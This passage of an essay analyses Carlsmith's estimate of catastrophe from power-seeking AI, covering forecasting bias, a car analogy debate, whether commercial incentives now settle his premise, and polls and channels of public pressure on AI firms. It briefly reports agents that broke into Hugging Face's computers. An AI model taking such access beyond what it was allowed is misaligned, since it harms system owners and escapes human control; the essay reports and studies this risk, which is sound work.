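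The bias can also work the other way. Soares argues that survival, not catastrophe, is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If survival takes five successes and a cautious forecaster gives each 80%, the chance of survival is only 33%. Caution about each step thus lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome the forecaster has divided into steps. Estimating the conclusion directly avoids this, but makes it easy to overlook how many things have to happen. Carlsmith tried versions with fewer premises or about avoiding catastrophe and got about the same answer each time, though he admits that he was already used to his original six premises. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe to above 10%.

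The incentives premise has little to do with these disagreements. Raising its probability from 80% to 100% would increase Carlsmith's original overall estimate only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

### Cars in hindsight

Kokotajlo tested Carlsmith's style of reasoning on cars. Someone at the dawn of the steam engine who wondered whether self-propelled vehicles would be useful, if engineers could build them, could have had doubts like Carlsmith's. The engines of the day stayed in one place, and a specialised machine such as a conveyor belt would do most particular jobs better. Kokotajlo thinks this person could still have been more than 90% sure that such vehicles would be useful, and that similar doubts therefore need not keep anyone's estimate for APS systems at 80%.

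A commenter replied that one known success is very weak evidence. Carlsmith gave his doubts a 20% chance of being right, so he would predict that doubts of that strength turn out wrong about four times in five, and a case where they did is no surprise. If one forecaster says 80% and another says 95%, a single success favours the second by a ratio of 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. The evidence is even weaker when somebody picked the case because it succeeded. Ten technologies chosen without knowing the outcome would be a much better test. The chance that all ten succeed would be 60% if the 95% forecaster was right, but only 11% if the 80% forecaster was.

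Kokotajlo accepted most of this and said he had meant only that someone can have such doubts and still be highly confident. The commenter was not convinced of that either, because nobody who has grown up with cars can forget how useful they are. Kokotajlo then suggested using a future technology that everyone already expects to be useful. This would avoid hindsight, but it would test whether people agree rather than whether they are right.

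### What events have settled

Carlsmith never defined how strong an incentive has to be for his premise to hold. In an online argument about his 80% estimate, one participant offered to bet that the premise was true if it meant spending more than $1 billion a year on the goal. The premise now clearly meets that standard, since Anthropic's computing agreements alone are far larger.

The other participant gave the premise a probability of 90% to 95% and had a more demanding version of it in mind. By the time companies can build full APS systems, some other design might be more competitive. Strategically aware planners might become attractive only after those other systems had automated most of the economy, a possibility that sales of today's agents can't rule out.

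Some products on the market already meet parts of Carlsmith's definition. Agents plan, and Claude Mythos Preview came close to advanced capability in hacking. Strategic awareness is harder to judge. The agents that broke into Hugging Face evidently treated access to someone else's computers as useful, but that requires far less than understanding what lasting power over people would bring. When customers pay for a repaired program, the purchase also doesn't show whether they needed a system that understands power.

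Someone whose estimate was 80% in 2021 should therefore have one well above that now. The main remaining doubt is about strategic awareness, mostly whether systems with it will be needed rather than whether companies would hesitate to build them.

### A worried majority

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. Even with a random sample of only 1,000 people, the margin of error would be about three points, too small to put the majority in doubt.

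People who agree that AI is moving too fast may want different things done about it, because "AI" covers chatbots, faked videos and data centres as well as planning systems. Asking whether AI is moving too fast also doesn't measure what people would give up to slow it down. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll in October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity, but "somewhat likely" could mean 10% to one person and 60% to another, and "someday" sets no date.

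Companies can largely ignore this worry because the worried public provides only part of their income. Anthropic's 250 or so largest customers each pay at least $10 million a year, which adds up to about $2.5 billion or more. More than 10 million people would have to cancel a $20-a-month subscription for the company to lose that much. Few will, since one person's cancellation doesn't change the pace of AI, and many people use it at work because their employer pays for it.

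The government can act against majority opinion. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown seven months after the Pew poll. Politicians respond mainly to opinions that change votes, and people who think AI is moving too fast may still vote based on prices or immigration.

Public opinion has more force where people can reject something directly. Referendums stopped new nuclear plants in Italy and Switzerland. The United States has no national referendum, but citizens can put laws on the ballot in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. Residents can also oppose a data centre in their town, which raises the cost of computing for every developer, although a company can often build somewhere else. Jurors come from the same public, so widespread distrust of AI could make lawsuits more expensive.

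Companies also hire from the public, and Amodei argued that because recruits are scarce, they can pressure developers. More than a thousand AI employees signed the July letter about pacing.

A serious accident would probably make all these channels more effective. Carlsmith expects major failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and he notes that people have shown restraint before despite incentives not to. He writes that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they had by 2021. His main worry is that this response could be too slow. If AI automates its own development, the next generation of planners could be in use before a legislature has finished investigating the previous generation's failures.
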